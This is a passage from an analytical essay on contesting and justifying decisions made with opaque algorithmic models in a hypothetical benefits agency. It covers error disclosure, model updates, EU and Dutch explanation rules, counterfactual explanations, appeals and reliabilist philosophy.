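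A strong disparity between groups, or an imbalance between types of error, would create a rebuttable presumption in favour of disclosure. The operator would have to justify the pattern or reveal more about the model, perhaps in stages or only to an oversight body. The type of error matters because a model can treat groups unequally even when their overall error rates are the same. COMPAS, an American risk score, had similar overall error rates for Black and White defendants, but it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend and that White defendants would not.

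Operators can sometimes rebut the presumption. Cofone and Strandburg accept that wrongly refusing food stamps to a family in need is worse than wrongly granting them, so a fair system may wrongly grant them more often than it wrongly refuses them. They also accept that a rough method may be good enough for a first cut before a closer review. The agency could defend its risk score as such a method, since a caseworker reviews every flag. That defence might excuse many wrong flags, but not their concentration in group B.

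The proposal needs two refinements. One is that a rule would have to specify whether regulators should judge imbalance by the number of errors or by their rate. The agency wrongly flags 3,500 honest people and misses 500 frauds, so it seems to err against claimants if the regulator compares numbers. But it flags only 3.6% of honest people and misses 25% of frauds, so it seems to err in claimants' favour if the regulator compares rates.

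Cofone and Strandburg say it is reasonable to conclude that a system is unbiased if two groups have the same error profile, but that holds only when the profile measures errors against the right decision. They recognise that operators usually have to approximate the right decision, and suggest using the model's own training or test data as a minimum. For the health-care score, those data were costs, and the error profile would have looked nearly the same for Black and White patients. A disclosure rule should therefore also require some labels from a source other than the one that trained the model.

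Even after a breach, an operator may object that publishing the details would help people cheat. Cofone and Strandburg reply that accurate systems are usually hard to game, and that very inaccurate ones have little accuracy to protect. The objection is more plausible for moderately accurate systems, but disclosing their details can also help honest people correct mistakes. A group B claimant who learned that the score used dates from her letters could check those dates.

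### What an update does to the record

A track record is evidence about the version of a system that produced it. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) discuss what happens when an operator changes a system that people have learned to use. Update opacity, a term from Hatherley's earlier work, occurs when expert users cannot say why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input.

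In one hypothetical example, a system advises emergency staff on whether to transfer stroke patients. New scanner software changes the images, so the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Its overall accuracy improves slightly and it stays within every regulatory limit, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. A doctor who has spent eight months learning when to rely on the system doesn't know that its recommendations for these patients have changed.

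An operator can't avoid the problem by never updating, because the world changes too. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, which mutated so that many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. Nor can it announce every small change, because users would stop reading. Ferrario and Hatherley propose recording a set of measurements **m** when the system goes into use at time t₀, repeating them after each update at time tᵢ, and telling users when

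Δ(**m**(t₀), **m**(tᵢ)) > ε,

where Δ is a measure of the difference and ε is a threshold that the operator sets in advance. The simplest version of Δ adds up the absolute changes.

Suppose the agency has repaired its score and records the percentage of honest people flagged in each of groups A and B, and the percentage of frauds caught. It sets ε at 1 percentage point.

| | Group A | Group B | Frauds caught | Total change |
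|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.5 | 3.0 | 75.0 | – |
| After the first update | 2.5 | 3.2 | 75.3 | 0.5 |
| After the second update | 2.5 | 3.5 | 76.0 | 1.5 |

The second update triggers a notice to caseworkers, even though group B's rate is still less than one and a half times group A's and part of the change is an improvement. Comparing each version with the starting point, not with the version before it, stops small changes from accumulating unnoticed. But once the total passes 1, later updates will keep triggering notices unless the system drifts back or someone resets the starting point. The rule can detect only changes in what the agency measures. If the second update doubled the wrong flags among people over 60 without much affecting these three figures, nobody would receive a notice.

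An update also weakens the evidence from a clean record. If the document reader had processed 60,000 letters without attributing one to the wrong person, the 3/n rule would put the error rate below 1 in 20,000. After an update and 300 more letters without such an error, the new version's own record shows only that its rate is below 1 in 100. The agency can recover much of the lost evidence by running the new version on old letters whose correct readings it knows.

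This works less well for the risk score. Suppose the agency runs the new version on last year's claims, and it flags 4,200 claims that the old version also flagged, plus 800 others. Almost none of those 800 have a verdict, because the old version never flagged them. To judge the change, the agency would have to investigate a sample of them.

The operator also has to know when the model has been updated. The agency's language model belongs to an outside firm, so the contract should require notice of changes and, if possible, let the agency keep the old version running while it tests the new one.

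### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. As Ferrario and Hatherley set out, the provider must have a plan for post-market monitoring and keep collecting and analysing information about the system's performance in real use and the risks it creates. The system needs a new assessment if a change alters its purpose, or if a change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. Changes to a learning system do not require a new assessment if the provider specified and documented them in advance. The stroke update could therefore be legal even if nobody notified the doctors, a gap the disclosure rule is meant to fill.

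Under Article 26 of the Act, the body that uses the system must also monitor its operation, and must suspend use if it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, including decisions about eligibility for public benefits, and the later date to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Until December 2027, a benefits agency that wants error limits and a suspension rule will have to find them in other laws or write them itself.

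## Contesting a decision that nobody can fully explain

The hypothetical agency may learn from monitoring that it wrongly flags 7.9% of the honest claimants in group B, but it cannot use that figure to clear any of them. A claimant who thinks she was wrongly flagged needs someone to look at her case again. Contestation is her demand that the agency review or revoke a decision it has already made.

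Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish contestation from recourse and from justification. Recourse concerns the next decision. For example, an applicant rejected by a hiring model might learn that one more internship would have got her an interview, and then do one. Justification, in their sense, concerns whether anyone should use the model at all, for everyone it affects. Experts have to establish that from the model's track record, and the developers and the operator bear the burden of proof, whereas in contestation the person affected has to find the error.

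Contestation is also adversarial. Someone who contests a decision suspects a mistake, whereas someone who wants recourse assumes that the decision was sound and that the advice matches the model. The operator may prefer that a mistake isn't found, because it could then lose people's trust or be held liable.

Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to overturn a decision from evidence that shows a serious possibility of error and so triggers a review. They hold a claimant's information only to the lower standard. They also ask only for "information", which doesn't have to explain the decision. If the agency told a claimant that the model's score for her claim was uncertain, she would have a reason to ask for a review without knowing why the score was high.

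For simplicity, they assume that the decision is fully automated, but at the agency a caseworker reviews each flag. A claimant may therefore have to contest the score, the caseworker's use of it, or both.

### Computing a counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's data would have had to differ for the model's output to change. For example, a bank might tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) showed how to compute such explanations without interpreting the model's internals.

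Training adjusts a model's weights, whereas the search for a counterfactual keeps them fixed and adjusts the person's data. If x is her data, f(x) her score and y′ the score she would have needed, the search looks for the altered data x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is large when the score for the altered data is far from the target, and d measures how far the altered data are from her real data. The computer solves for x′, increases λ to penalize missing the target more heavily, and solves again until the score is close enough. Because the search can get stuck on a poor answer, Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points. The different answers can also serve as alternative explanations.

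The result depends heavily on how d measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is a typical distance between people's values for feature k and the median value. Suppose a flagged claimant would have escaped the flag with a monthly income 600 higher or with a gap between jobs two months shorter. If MAD is 400 for income and half a month for gaps, the distances are 1.5 and 4, so the search would choose income. Without the division, they would be 600 and 2, and it would choose the gap.

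Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With plain squared distance, the search produced impossible people, including one with a grade-point average of 8.4 and several whose race was a fraction or a negative number. They then allowed only the two real values for race and used the formula above. For three white students, the new counterfactuals changed only the exam score. For two Black students, they also changed the student's race to white, so the network's predictions evidently depended on race.

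The agency could not use quite the same search on its random forest. The forest's score moves in jumps, so the search has no slope to follow. The computer would instead have to try many altered files and keep the closest one that is not flagged. The agency would also need the version of the model that made the decision. Wachter and colleagues point out that an operator must either compute counterfactuals when it makes the decision or keep a copy of the model for later. If the agency updated its score in March and used the new version to answer a January complaint, it would be explaining a decision that the old version made.

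### Discrimination

Huang and Grote go through several grounds for contesting a decision and ask whether a counterfactual would expose the fault in each case. Discrimination is the most promising ground. A Finnish man asked why his loan application had been automatically rejected and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). He could use that answer without knowing anything about the model's internals.

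The counterfactual is often only part of the case a person needs to make to contest a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for low-skill service jobs with employers that used a personality test. It would have helped him to learn that a better test result would have got him an interview. But he would still have needed to show that his condition caused the poor result and that it had little bearing on the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not have.

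A rejection also has many true counterfactuals, which Huang and Grote call the Rashomon problem. Perhaps Behm would have succeeded with a better test result, or with more work experience. An explanation meant for recourse should cite something the person can change, such as experience. To contest the decision, she usually needs to hear about features that she cannot easily change and that the operator should not have used, such as race or age. One explanation will rarely serve both purposes, and an operator that chooses which to give can choose one that gives her no grounds to contest the decision.

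Huang and Grote therefore argue that a person should be able to rely on any counterfactual that would have reversed the decision, even if it is not the smallest change. Suppose Kenji would have got a job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. Some formula may count the extra year as the smaller change, but he should still be able to contest the decision on the grounds of race.

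Checking features one at a time can miss a combination that would have changed the decision. A woman of colour who was denied an interview might still have been denied one as a white woman or as a man of colour, but have got one as a white man. With k yes-or-no features there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to check, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

This growth is a bigger problem for people than for the computer. The agency's forest makes 10,000 comparisons per claim, so checking 1,023 versions of a file takes about ten million comparisons, which a computer could do in roughly a second. People have the much harder task of deciding which features are inadmissible and recognising which of the 1,023 answers matters to a particular claimant.

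Counterfactuals have a more basic limit in the agency's case. The agency kept group membership out of the model, so changing a claimant's group from B to A would not change her score. This would suggest that her group made no difference, even though honest people in group B are three times as likely to be flagged. Other features, such as her district, can stand in for her group, and a counterfactual that changes only the protected feature cannot detect this. The group figures do detect it, but they cannot prove that her own flag was wrong.

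### Patterns that do not fit the person, and plain errors

A model can be accurate overall, use only acceptable features, and still be wrong about a particular person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that it would not have made this prediction if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and his problem is too much iron. Even if the model is 95% accurate, he now has a good argument that his prediction is among the 5% that are wrong.

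The counterfactual helped him because it showed which part of the pattern did not fit, but he needed to know about iron, anaemia and thalassemia to recognise this. The operator could not easily have picked that counterfactual for him, because it would have needed to know where its model fails, and it would probably have fixed the failures it knew about.

Counterfactuals are least useful for errors in data or computation. Aisha, another of Huang and Grote's examples, cannot get a mortgage because the bank's system has calculated too high a ratio of debt to income. The cause might be a typing mistake, an old record or a wrong formula. If the bank told her the ratio below which it would have approved her, she could calculate her own and see that something was wrong. But the bank could equally send her a counterfactual about her savings, which would not reveal the mistake.

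Huang and Grote recommend that the bank ask her to check its record. Their claim that this guarantees the discovery of any input error is too strong, since people overlook mistakes and may not know what an entry means. Checking the record also won't reveal a wrong formula unless the bank includes the results of its calculations, such as the ratio. But it is much better than waiting for a counterfactual that happens to expose the error. If the agency had sent the 90 seasonal workers the dates that its language model misread, many could have corrected them without any explanation of the risk score.

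### Letting people question the model

To address these difficulties, Huang and Grote propose letting each person ask the model several questions of their own. Behm could have asked what would have happened if he had scored better on the personality test, and then if he had been of a different race. He could have used what he knew about himself to ask questions that no automatic search would have tried, and the employer would no longer have controlled which explanations he received.

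They accept that the number of questions must be limited. With enough answers, someone can reconstruct a model, learn how to get around it, or infer private facts about the people in its training data. Suppose the agency gives ten questions to each of the 5,000 claimants it flags. The 1,500 fraudsters among them would have 15,000 questions in total. If they shared the answers, they could learn a good deal about avoiding a flag next year.

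With only ten questions, a person has to choose them well. Huang and Grote suggest either starting with the most plausible suspicion or spreading the questions over different kinds of features. A short document listing the features that matter most on average would help, as would an adviser who knows the model, the law and earlier cases. Huang and Grote compare this adviser to a doctor who asks a patient with headaches about habits the patient had not thought to mention.

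The cost would be moderate. Giving each of the 5,000 flagged claimants half an hour with a helper would take 2,500 hours a year, or about one and a half full-time jobs. The agency should probably pay an independent advice service to provide this help, because a helper who answers to the agency would have a conflict of interest.

### Challenges that need no insight into the model

Many good challenges do not depend on the model. A claimant can win by showing that the agency used wrong data, as with the misread dates, or that a rule does not apply to her. If the agency stopped her payment because her savings were too high, but the money belonged to her mother, she needs the bank records and the text of the rule. She can also bring new evidence, such as a letter from an employer confirming that she worked odd shifts after her job officially ended.

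She can also ask for a new decision, which Wachter and colleagues say could take four forms. A person could decide again, either ignoring the algorithm or considering its output along with the claimant's objections. Or the algorithm could decide again, either using data that a person has corrected or without any human involvement. If a person ignores the algorithm, an explanation of the original score makes no difference to the result. In the other forms, the claimant may need to know what to object to.

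A fresh decision by a person is therefore the most direct way for one claimant to get around opacity. But it leaves the fault in place for everyone else, and it cannot undo an investigation that has already happened. It also works only if the reviewer can reach a view from the file. If the only suspicious thing in the file is a risk score of 0.60, she would have to decide whether the score alone is enough.

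### Two American courts

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas considered a statistical model that estimated how much each teacher had raised pupils' test scores. The school district used the results in decisions to dismiss teachers. The company that owned the model kept its formulas secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores. The district also told teachers that it would not correct one person's score, because that would require rerunning the whole analysis, which was expensive and might change everyone else's score.

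The judge let the teachers' claim about unfair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to find out whether their scores were wrong. He rejected their argument that the scores were too poor a measure for the district to use at all. In Huang and Grote's terms, the teachers did better on contestation than on justification. The parties settled later that year, so the court never made a final ruling on the procedure.

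The Wisconsin Supreme Court had been more accepting of secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016). COMPAS scores in Eric Loomis's sentencing report rated him as high risk. He argued that he could not challenge their accuracy because the tool's developer kept its method secret. The court upheld his sentence, partly because he could check the answers and public records used to produce the scores, and partly because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It added that judges must not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports must warn them about the tool's limits.

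The different outcomes make some sense, since Loomis could check his inputs and his scores were one factor among several. But checking inputs catches only some errors. Loomis could have found that his report listed an arrest that never happened, but not that the tool gave too much weight to a real one. Disclosure might have helped him, since COMPAS is not especially complex, but it would do little for a defendant whose score came from a large neural network.

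### The right to an explanation in European law

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people significantly affected by a fully automated decision can usually demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017, Wachter and colleagues read this as a right to a general description of the system, with no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision.

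The EU's Court of Justice took a different view on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, even though her credit score was good. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation she receives must enable her "to understand and challenge the automated decision".

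The company must therefore describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data in a concise, easily understood form, according to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If a company believes the information includes a trade secret, it must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side (MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025)).

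The ruling gives people a firmer basis for contesting decisions than they had in 2017, but organisations still do not know exactly what information they have to provide. *Going Beyond “Computer Says No”* (2026), an article in the *Tilburg Law Review*, points out that the Court left open what counts as meaningful information, and looks to computer science and American standards bodies for an answer.

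These rights depend on whether the decision was fully automated. A decision is clearly fully automated when the agency's software stops a payment under the savings rule and sends a letter. When the software produces a risk score, the answer depends on what the caseworker does with it. Struycken (2025), a Dutch state secretary for justice, writes in a letter that a person's involvement is meaningful only if that person can judge whether the selection was right in the particular case. The caseworker has to know how the automated process works and how it influences the final decision. The agency's caseworkers see only a number, so their review might not count as meaningful.

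Some organisations make decisions without even a nominal human review. In October 2026, the Dutch data protection authority reported on 29 debt collectors, some of which used AI and information from social media to estimate whether people could pay. Some of their decisions were fully automated, in breach of the law, and the authority thinks many collectors do not know the rules (Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026)). It wants a person involved in every decision with serious consequences.

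### The Dutch draft on opaque models

On 21 April 2026, the same authority published draft guidance on explaining automated decisions. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation that organisations would have to give. The general one would come before the decision and cover the types of data used and their overall weight. The personal one would be given on request and cover the data used about that person, the weight of each factor in their case, any intermediate scores, and how all this led to the decision.

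The draft is strictest about opaque models. According to PPC Land, the authority believes that no current technique explains them well enough for this purpose, and that an organisation must work out before deployment whether it can meet its duty. It also rejects asking a language model to explain itself. The explanation that the square root of 9 is 3 because 3 times 3 is 9 justifies the answer without describing how the model found it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 is a similar case.

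Read literally, this could stop the agency from using its language model in any fully automated decision. That seems stricter than necessary for claimants to be able to contest decisions. Suppose the agency writes, "We ended your claim because we read 12 March as your last day of work in the attached letter." The claimant can check the date and object to it, even though nobody can explain how the network extracted it from the letter. The authority's position is more convincing for a model that assesses the whole claim, since the claimant would have nothing comparable to check.

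The draft would let organisations withhold some details to protect a real trade secret or prevent a demonstrable risk of cheating, but they could not refuse to explain altogether. They would have to say that the explanation is incomplete and why. The consultation closed on 26 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Data Protection Authority's inquiry into right to explanation in automated decision-making*, 2026), and the authority has apparently not published a final version yet.

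### Rules still to take effect

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader than the GDPR in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the operator for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A claimant could therefore use Article 86 even if the caseworker's review was meaningful, but it doesn't give her a right to have the decision changed.

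The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. But the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for public benefits to December 2027, so it is doubtful whether claimants can rely on the article before then.

California's privacy regulations give businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply with new rules on automated decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. People will be able to ask a business to explain the logic of the system and how the business used its output. Businesses must also let people opt out, although in many cases they can instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The rules apply to private businesses, so an American version of the invented agency would not have to follow them.

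### How many errors appeals correct

Even a good right of appeal helps only the people who use it. Suppose that, of the 3,500 honest people the agency flags, 10% appeal and 60% of those appeals succeed. The 350 appeals would correct 210 errors, or 6% of the total, and the other 3,290 people would remain wrongly flagged.

Some of the agency's wrongly flagged claimants will not know that they can appeal. In a survey for the Dutch data protection authority, nearly two in five people were unaware of their right to human intervention (PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026)). If 40% of the claimants are also unaware, the 350 appeals come from the 2,100 who know, so one in six of those who know appeals. If the agency informed everyone and the rest appealed at the same rate, there would be about 583 appeals, and the resulting 350 corrections would still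 fix only 10% of the errors.

Those who appeal may also differ from those who don't. People with little time, poor command of the language or a fear of officials are probably less likely to appeal, and an explanation may itself encourage or discourage them. Suppose that about 14% of the wrongly flagged people in group A appeal, but only 5% of those in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
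| Honest people flagged | 1,960 | 1,540 |
| Appeals | 273 | 77 |
| Successful appeals | 164 | 46 |
| Successful appeals per 10,000 honest claimants | 21 | 23 |
| Wrong flags per 10,000 honest claimants | 250 | 786 |

If the agency used successful appeals to measure its errors, it would miss the threefold difference between the two groups and conclude that it treats them almost equally. It also could not use appeals to measure missed fraud, because people don't appeal when the agency fails to flag them.

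Appeals are much more useful for finding out what kinds of faults exist. If a claimant proves that the language model misread "the Friday before Easter", the agency should search its files for similar letters and correct those cases as well. One successful appeal could then clear dozens of people who never complained. For this to work, the agency has to record why each appeal succeeded and send the reason to the people who maintain the system.

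### Automatic review and the burden of proof

One reply to the 6% figure is that the agency should act before anyone appeals. It could send every flagged claimant the facts it has extracted, ask for corrections, and have a second person review the claim. Another reply is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the agency has to show evidence of a problem beyond the score.

The two reforms have different effects. Suppose that in 60% of wrong flags the claimant can prove the mistake, in 25% neither side can prove anything, and in 15% the agency has other evidence that makes an honest claimant look suspicious. Claimants in the 25% group lose if they bear the burden of proof and win if the agency bears it.

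| | Errors corrected, burden on the claimant | Errors corrected, burden on the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who appeal (10%) | 210 (6%) | 298 (8.5%) |
| Automatic review of every flag | 2,100 (60%) | 2,975 (85%) |

Reversing the burden of proof does little on its own, because the agency would correct only 10% of its errors even if every appeal succeeded. Automatic review corrects far more errors. The figures for it are probably too high, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and a review of everyone would include many weaker cases. But if claimants could prove the mistake in only 40% of all wrong flags, automatic review would still correct 1,400 of them.

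Both reforms have drawbacks. At an hour per claim, reviewing all 5,000 flags would take about three full-time clerks. If the agency could not prove fraud in a quarter of the 1,500 real cases, reversing the burden would let 375 fraudsters go. The agency could reduce that number by applying the reversed burden only when it stops a payment, and letting a score alone justify a request for more documents.

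## What it takes to justify a decision made with an opaque model

Whether a risk score alone is a good enough reason to ask a claimant for documents, or to stop her payments, depends on what the agency has to justify. Someone who asks the agency to justify a flag could be asking whether the output is probably right, whether it is acceptable to use this system on these people, or what reason the agency can give the claimant.

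The answers can differ. If the agency chose claims for inspection by public lottery, the draw would predict nothing, so its output could not be right or wrong. But most people would probably accept the method, and "your number came up" would be a complete reason. If the agency stopped the benefit of anyone who missed an appointment, the software could apply the rule correctly and the reason would be clear, but the rule would be too harsh on people who were in hospital. If the agency used an accurate but opaque score, the output may be likely to be right even though the agency has no reason to give the claimant.

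Huang and Grote divide the justification for using a model into an epistemic part, about its reliability, and a moral part, about matters such as fairness and legitimacy. The moral part usually depends on the epistemic part, because an unreliable model will almost always treat some people unfairly. Huang and Grote don't require either part to include the reasons for a particular decision, though they note that Dishaw thinks a justification must convey those reasons.

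### The argument from reliability

Computational reliabilism is the main theory of how people can be justified in believing the output of a process they can't follow. Durán and Formanek adapted it from the work of the philosopher Alvin Goldman. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it.
2. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true results rather than false ones.
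3. People can establish that a computer process is reliable from evidence outside it, without surveying its steps.
4. People can therefore be justified in believing the output of an opaque process.

Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but if a bad machine made it by luck, today's cup is little evidence that tomorrow's will be good.

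Goldman's theory requires only that the process is reliable, not that anyone has shown it to be. Durán and Formanek ask for more, because scientists have to defend their methods. If a researcher cites a test as evidence that her simulation is reliable, she also needs reasons to think the test is reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start by placing households at random, so a faulty random-number generator would undermine its results. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

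Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a model is reliable. Researchers can check that the code solves the intended equations and that its results match measurements. They can also test whether quite different models give the same result, and look at how well a technique has worked in the past. Finally, they can draw on expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak evidence by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

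*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". The first is technical performance, such as error rates and the handling of data. The second is how well the model draws on established knowledge of its subject. The third is scrutiny by other people, through debate, testing and replication.

His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for new uses of existing drugs. It suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. The system had a good search method (the first type) and built in what researchers knew about genes, diseases and drugs (the second). Other scientists then warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the original team largely accepted this limit (the third). The agency could collect similar evidence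 about its risk score by auditing the score's errors, asking experienced investigators whether the inputs make sense, and letting outside researchers repeat the tests.

Durán thinks no single type of indicator is enough, but he gives no method for weighing different types against each other. If the score passed its audit and the investigators still thought it was nonsense, the agency could not use the theory to decide whether to trust the audit or the investigators. Durán and Jongsma write in *Response to our reviewers* that the most prominent worry their critics share is whether computational reliabilism has the merits its defenders claim, especially as an alternative to transparency.

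An earlier paper, *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021), makes the case against transparency. If a second program produces a heatmap to explain a black box, a doctor has no more reason to believe the second program than the first, so the second program needs justifying too. This is a good argument against trusting post hoc explanations that nobody has tested. It doesn't apply to a model that a person can read directly, such as a points table, because there is no second program. Reliabilists face a similar regress, since their tests have to be reliable too.

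### Reliable about what, and for whom?

The second premise requires a process to produce true results most of the time, so whether the agency's score meets it depends on what a flag means. If a flag means "this claimant is committing fraud", it is wrong 70% of the time, and no reliabilist could defend believing it. The score may be reliable if a flag means only that about 30% of claims like this one are fraudulent, compared with 2% of all claims. A caseworker who sees only a high number could easily mistake this much weaker claim for the stronger one.

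Even the weaker belief is false for some claimants. In the agency's monitoring, 38% of flags in group A were correct, but only 16% in group B. A caseworker who puts a flagged group B claimant's chance of fraud at 30% is therefore relying on a figure that is too high for that group.

The claimant also belongs to smaller groups. Suppose that 90 of the flagged claimants in group B are seasonal workers paid in cash, and that 9 of them committed fraud. The rate is 10%, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 18%. The agency can't tell whether these workers differ from the rest of group B. Narrower groups describe a person better but contain fewer cases, and the theory has no rule for how narrow the group should be.

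Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. He mentions Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations came close to the local doctors' best judgement. As with the sepsis model, good performance elsewhere may not carry over to a new population.

### Neither an instrument nor an expert

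People rely on many things they don't understand, including thermometers and mathematicians. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that scientists' reliance on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, doesn't have the same basis.

He begins with track records. The record of deep learning in general is little help, because nobody knows how many failed models researchers have thrown away. A particular model's test score is better evidence, but it may not carry over to new conditions. Models with equal scores can behave differently in use, and some fields often produce events that a test set barely covers.

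Scientists rely on an instrument because of its track record and because a physical process connects it to what it measures. That process stays the same when conditions do, even if nobody can explain it. Galileo improved his telescopes without a good theory of how lenses work, and people used litmus to test for acids centuries before modern chemistry. A computer simulation has no such physical link, but its makers know the equations and the methods for solving them. A neural network has neither advantage. It computes a function that training produced, and nobody knows what general principles, if any, the function follows.

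Deferring to an opaque model can't be justified in the same way as deferring to an expert. A physicist can reasonably believe a theorem without reading the proof if a respected mathematician vouches for it, but only because somebody can check the proof. Even if a neural network has something like reasons, nobody can examine them in this way. Attribution methods only estimate how the network's output would change if its input changed.

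Duede nevertheless thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning. He expects the justification to come from a new kind of evidence, which scientists would gain by experimenting on models as they do on nature, though he admits the techniques are not yet robust. He also says opacity doesn't matter when people can verify an output independently. People can do this with the dates that the agency's document reader extracts.

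His argument about track records is less of a problem for the agency than for a scientist exploring something new. The agency handles similar claims every year and can keep auditing them, so last year's record is decent evidence about this year's claims, though poor evidence about what will happen in a recession. This limitation matters because Durán defines reliability as a tendency to give true results across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't happened yet. An agency that doesn't know what its score relies on will struggle to predict which changes would make the score unreliable.

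### The comparison with medicines

Some defenders of opaque models argue that careful testing matters more than explanation. They point out that doctors use drugs without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Treatments based on plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

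The agency could test its score in a similar way. Suppose it randomly assigns 20,000 claims to two groups of 10,000 and investigates 500 claims in each. It uses the score to choose the 500 in the first group, and caseworkers use their own judgement to choose them in the second. The investigations find 150 frauds in the first group and 90 in the second. This would be good evidence that the score is better than caseworkers at finding fraud, even if nobody knew how the score works.

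But aspirin resembles Duede's physical instruments in that next year's tablets will contain the same molecule and act on much the same chemistry. The score, by contrast, depends on patterns that can disappear when fraudsters change their habits or the agency changes a form. The difference is one of degree, since patients vary too, but the agency would need to repeat its trial more often.

A patient also takes a drug for her own benefit and can usually refuse it, whereas an honest claimant whom the score flags has to bear a burden for other people's benefit. The trial could count delayed payments and unpaid rent as well as frauds, but even a good overall result would not show that the agency is justified in imposing those harms on her in particular.

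### Two models with the same record

Suppose two models flag the same 5,000 claimants, of whom 1,500 are committing fraud. Both models flag 4,200 of the claimants on the same basis. Of the other 800, 80 are committing fraud. Model D flags these 800 because documents are missing from their files. Model N flags them because their phone numbers have a certain country code, a proxy for national origin. The models agree on these 800 because the record office in that country has closed, so people from there can't get their documents.

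The models have the same error rates, overall and in every group, so outcome monitoring would show no difference between them. Yet many people would object much more strongly to N than to D. A reliabilist can try to explain this in two ways.

One answer is that the models only look equally reliable. If the record office reopens and 700 of the 800 people send in their documents, D will stop flagging those 700 and N will flag them all again. Because Durán defines reliability by how a process tends to perform, and not only by its past record, he can say that N was less reliable all along. This is a good answer if the office might reopen, but if it has closed for good, the two models may never give different results.

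The other answer uses the indicators. Durán discusses a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals in over 1,850 ID photos. Its AUC was 0.95, close to perfect. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photos. Durán still denies that this output could justify believing that a person is a criminal. The network is not connected to what researchers know about crime, including the fact that societies decide what counts as a crime. By the same standard, an official could explain why missing documents leave a claim unverified, but not why a country code would.

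Applying this standard requires knowing what each model responds to, which seems to bring back the demand for transparency. A reliabilist can reply that external tests are enough. The agency could add the missing documents to copies of the 800 files and see whether the flags disappear, then run the same test by changing the country codes. This would distinguish D from N without anyone surveying either model's steps, provided somebody thought to test the country code.

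A more serious difficulty is that Durán's definition counts an algorithm as reliable if it gives true outputs most of the time. He doubts that the face classifier would stay accurate on a larger and more varied set of photos. But if it did, it would meet his definition, and his objection would have to rest on something other than reliability. The same could happen with N. Suppose researchers thoroughly document that a criminal gang recruits recent arrivals from one country. N would then have both a good record and established knowledge behind it, but it would still be wrong to treat the 720 honest people as suspects because of where they come from.

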